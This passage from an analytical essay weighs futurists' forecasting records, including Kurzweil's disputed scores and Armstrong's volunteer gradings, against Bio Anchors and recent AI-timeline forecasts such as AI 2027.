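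Kurzweil marked a forecast "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within the next year or two. He argued that this was fair because the book gave its forecasts by decade and his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. His score would be 78% without these near misses, but many of the forecasts he marked fully correct are also doubtful. For example, he predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. He also predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence included a jacket with pockets for gadgets.

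John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, made a similar complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He found that Kurzweil defended some forecasts by their exact wording and others by stretching the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil claimed success for his forecast of displays in eyeglasses because a few existed and he had never said they would be common. But he claimed success for his forecast that three-dimensional chips would be common, even though Rennie considered them a niche product. Rennie also thought some of Kurzweil's clear successes were unoriginal. People often praise Kurzweil for writing in 1990 that the public would use computer networks in everyday life, but by 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and exchange messages.

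Independent scorers were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". Of their votes, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the figures were 30% and 57%. This difference suggests that the results depend heavily on who does the scoring. By Luu's count, the first group cast only 506 votes, or about three per statement.

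How a passage is divided into statements also affects the result. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, so a single wrong forecast counted as both a hit and a miss. Under Luu's rule, the whole passage would be one miss. *Assessing Kurzweil* says that even 30% is far better than chance, since the statements were not simple yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't give the percentage expected by chance.

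In 2020 Stuart Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who cast 3,078 votes. This time only about 24% were "true" or "weakly true", and 52% were plain "false". Virtual reality accounted for many of the worst failures. Every volunteer who voted on it rejected the statement that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The best-rated statement was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong was more impressed by the next best, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption but databases would still record almost everything they did.

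### Pooling votes or averaging them

Luu reanalysed the 2019 data and counted only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) as "true". About 12% of all votes were "true", but he objected that this doesn't mean 12% of the statements were true. He instead averaged the votes on each statement, with 1 for "true" and 5 for "false", and rounded to the nearest grade.

The pooled share of "true" votes can differ from the share of statements that count as true by their mean grade. Suppose ten volunteers grade ten statements, scoring true as 1 and false as 5. If they all agree that one statement is true and nine are false, both shares are 10%. If instead one volunteer calls every statement true and the other nine call every statement false, 10% of the votes are still "true", but each statement has a mean of (1 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 4.6, so none of them counts as true.

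But averaging can hide a clear majority, as it could in Albright's study. Eight votes of "true" and two of "false" average 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, where 52% of the votes were "false" but only 32 of the 105 statements, or 30%, averaged out as "false". Luu's 3% is therefore the share of statements that nearly everyone agreed were true, which is a harder test than a majority vote.

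The pooled figure of 12% is close to the share of statements that a typical volunteer called true, although Luu also calls it meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. Skipping is a fair worry in general, but 24 of the 34 volunteers graded all 105 statements. Armstrong found that leaving out the four who had skipped around did not change the result to two significant figures.

| Scorer | Forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
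|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | True, or expected within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | True, or expected within a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | The same forecasts for 2009 | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | About 24% |
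| Luu, using Armstrong's data | The same 105 | Mean vote rounds to "true" | 3% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |

Karnofsky places Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", judging him too aggressive but crediting him with some notable hits. "Mediocre" seems reasonable for his forecasts for 2009. His record for 2019 is poor even if "weakly true" counts in full, since unfavourable votes outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. Luu found that Kurzweil's hits were mostly safe forecasts, such as that there would be no global economic collapse, which weakens the excuse that bold forecasts should fail more often.

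A better defence is that Kurzweil was often early. Most of his forecasts would stay true once they came true, so Armstrong suggested scoring the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years too optimistic. If Kurzweil instead expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the right year to score the list again would be 2039.

### Scoring forecasts with language models

Arb's study, which was scored by hand, took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025) tested whether language models could do the rest of the work, finding the forecasts in a text and scoring them. The test used a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 forecasts.

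OpenAI's GPT-4o was too inconsistent, finding anywhere from 6 to 17 forecasts in the same article on different runs. The company's reasoning model, o1, was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In the run that Spicer reported, o1 found 10 of Arb's 14 forecasts. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because it didn't classify them as related to technology, and two about space, which Spicer thinks it had merged with similar ones. It gave 7 of the 10 matched forecasts the same score as Arb, so it reproduced half of Arb's results overall.

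The sample is so small that seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of agreement between about 40% and 89%. Spicer also chose the run because he felt it was representative, and he had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, which were generally more lenient. Agreement with Arb is a doubtful goal, since Luu's main complaint was that Arb had been too lenient. Spicer didn't try to automate the difficulty ratings, which he expected to be harder to do. OpenAI has since released far more capable models, which may well be more consistent, but anyone using them would still have to decide whether a near miss counts and whether every part of a forecast must be true.

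## Does this record make long-range AI forecasts more believable?

Karnofsky's answer to Cowen reasons from the three writers' record to forecasts of transformative AI, roughly as follows:

1. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein forecast casually, giving no probabilities and little reasoning, and were still right fairly often.
2. People who forecast transformative AI work much harder. They survey hundreds of AI researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports, train themselves in calibration and state probabilities.
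3. Their forecasts should therefore be at least as good as the writers'.
4. Even if they are only as good, that is enough to take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century.

Karnofsky acknowledges that AI forecasts might be "Asimov-ish", with a hit rate of about 50% on hard questions, or "Heinlein-ish" and worth very little. If the two possibilities are equally likely, averaging the writers' hit rates on difficult forecasts (48% for Asimov and 6% for Heinlein) gives an AI forecast about a 27% chance of coming true. A 27% chance of a change as big as the industrial revolution would be well worth preparing for. But this calculation assumes that forecasts of transformative AI are comparable to the forecasts Arb scored, which isn't obvious.

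### The forecasts Karnofsky was defending

His estimates rested largely on Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model to do the hardest tasks people do, using several guesses based on biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then worked out when someone could afford that much computation, which depends on how fast spending grows, hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

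Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* presents Cotra's results alongside a survey of AI researchers and a report on "semi-informative priors". The report used only basic facts, such as how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested.

| Forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% by 2060 | About 70% |
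| Bio Anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About 67% |

*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compared his summary with the reports and found that the numbers essentially agreed. It read Bio Anchors as giving a probability of 18% by 2036 and 50% by 2050, so his summary was slightly more cautious.

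### Luu's objection to guessed inputs

Luu rejects the second step of the argument. He thinks Bio Anchors, despite its hundreds of pages and complex model, basically uses the futurists' method with probabilities added. He says most of the variation in its answer comes from how much computation a dollar will buy. The model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI if hardware stops improving after 2025, and an 88% chance if computation becomes free. Luu thinks 34% is too high without a strong argument for it, and 88% is too low.

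The report predicted that hardware would improve by six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, and treated four as conservative. Luu sees no good reason to count on even four, and says the estimate came from someone without deep expertise in chips. By comparison, he says, a good forecast in 2000 of computing in 2022 would have required reading the semiconductor industry's roadmaps, understanding why companies had recently beaten them, and judging which experimental chip designs might work. That forecast would have given a range of outcomes, with a substantial probability of a severe slowdown.

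He would find a plain guess of 10%, 50% or 80% by 2100 plausible, and he thinks stating it as a guess would be more honest about the uncertainty than deriving the same number from a model with a guessed input. He calls the probabilities "window dressing". But even when the model is poor, they have one use, because other people can score them later, which nobody can do properly for Kahn and Wiener's "very likely".

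In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had already conceded many of the model's weaknesses, agreeing that the report leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of getting training data. He used the report to decide which probabilities he would find hard to defend. He could sympathise with probabilities from one in three to 90% for 2100, and from 25% to 75% for 2060.

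Karnofsky's range for 2100 is almost the same as the 34% to 88% that Luu gives as evidence against the model. Luu's example therefore weakens the single figure of 80% more than it weakens Karnofsky's looser claim. It still weakens the looser claim somewhat, because the 34% also depends on guesses, including one about algorithms.

### Checking the inputs to Bio Anchors

Nobody can score the forecast for 2036 yet, but some of the model's inputs can already be checked. Scott Alexander checked them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a comparison by John Crox with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices, including the one Luu attacked, were fairly close. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, or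 threefold.

She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input. Her main source was a paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become an easy task.

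The effect on the date is large. Multiplying the growth in computation by the gain in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute". Cotra's figures imply growth of about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's imply 10.7 times. If the amount needed is 12 orders of magnitude above the level of 2020, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

12 / log₁₀ *g*.

This takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at the measured rate, which moves the date from 2042 to 2032. The full models are more complicated, but they behave similarly. A 2023 update by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

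Astral Codex Ten describes the original median, in the 2050s, as about twenty years too late. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so this judgment is based on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. But the error in the input is documented, and Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

Luu was therefore right that the answer could depend on a poorly supported number, though his example was a different one. Five years of data also can't show whether hardware will improve a millionfold, so his original doubt remains. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose critique Luu cites, had mentioned the weak evidence on algorithms only briefly. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, saw that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model's forecast was too certain because it used single values for inputs that should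 have been ranges. Readers could change the inputs, but Cotra's published forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

Alexander draws the encouraging lesson that correcting one input would have produced a remarkably good forecast. This assumes that Cotra would have left the other inputs alone. A forecaster who gets a startling date from a model may well adjust the other inputs until the date looks reasonable.

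Karnofsky wanted people to take seriously the possibility of transformative AI by 2036, but he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance above 50%. He also wrote that better estimates of algorithms, hardware and spending would probably not change the overall picture radically. Transformative AI by 2036 has since come to look more likely, and his limit has come to look too strict, because a median of 2030 implies a chance above 50%.

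### Which old forecasts are most like AI forecasts?

Forecasts about computing have done better than most, with 80% correct in Albright's study, which is a point in Karnofsky's favour. But Luu found that futurists writing around 2000 made some of their worst mistakes by assuming that computer performance would keep growing exponentially, even though undergraduate courses already taught that this growth faced serious obstacles. A good record during one period of steady growth is therefore limited evidence of how well forecasts will do in the next period.

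A larger problem is that a hit rate averages over very different claims. Asimov's success in predicting phone screens is almost no evidence of when machines will be able to do scientific research. A writer whose forecasts came true half the time doesn't have a 50% chance of being right about each one, because the safe forecasts will have done better than the bold ones, and forecasts of transformative AI are bolder than nearly anything Arb scored.

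Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy is a closer match, since it also extended a curve to predict a single unprecedented event. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year annually within ten years, at which point anyone alive could expect to live indefinitely. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. He had overestimated the rate of progress and forecast the event too early, whereas Cotra underestimated it and probably put her date too late.

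Earlier forecasts of machine intelligence are the closest match to today's long-range AI forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, based on 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third predicted it would arrive roughly 15 to 25 years later, no matter when the forecast was made, which suggests that people were choosing a date a comfortable distance away. The paper also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, later traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake, but the clustering around 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

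Open Philanthropy's review of past AI forecasts, which Karnofsky quotes, placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known forecasts were. *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post from about 2014, gives the impression, without a systematic count, that futurists are much better at judging what is possible than when it will happen. It points out that few intellectuals in 1955, apart from some such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann, thought general machine intelligence was feasible. If that impression is right, the record supports Karnofsky's broad claim that transformative AI is possible more strongly than it supports any particular date.

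### AI forecasts that have come due

More recent AI forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating the pace of progress. The largest test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known. These mostly looked two or three years ahead. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

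| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

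Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals, but showed no advantage over extending the trend. This counts against the second step of Karnofsky's argument, because the forecasters were careful, stated probabilities and debated their reasons with each other.

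One-year forecasts have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was 40% for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

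The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), erred the other way. It described month by month how AI might reach superhuman ability in 2027. The forecasters considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They have since graded themselves by pace, where 50% would mean that a year of real progress covers six months of the scenario.

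In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on the measurable forecasts was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative forecasts on schedule. The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the forecasts. Averaging the 15 individual forecasts gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category. Some of the qualitative successes were easy. For example, the graders admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

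By August the estimate had risen, with Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) putting the pace at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older forecasts from the count, which may explain part of the rise. Their biggest measured error was in how prominent AI would be in a survey of the public. In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

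One of the weakest measures in August was how much AI was speeding up AI research. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This relied on the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the lead is uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI to start outperforming the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

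*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the AI 2027 team's timelines lengthened during 2025. By spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but when the date moves by a year or more within months, any single version should carry a wide margin of error.

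A broader comparison from October 2026 also found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. His own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype, also underestimated progress.

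### From a few years to several decades

These results cover three years at most, and errors in a growth rate hardly show in that time. The yearly growth factor for effective compute was about three times what Cotra had assumed. Over ten years, an error of that size compounds to a factor of about 50,000. People can therefore forecast next year's test scores quite well and still be wrong by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

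Forecasting test scores also differs from forecasting transformative AI. A test score measures what a model can do under set conditions, but AI's power to transform the world also depends on factories, laws and how people choose to use it. The 2022 forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture, where construction and cost matter more. If AI's wider effects meet similar obstacles, people could underestimate what models can do and still expect the transformation too soon.

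Short-range accuracy also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped it would, but found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

The tournament's next large group of questions is due to be scored in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.
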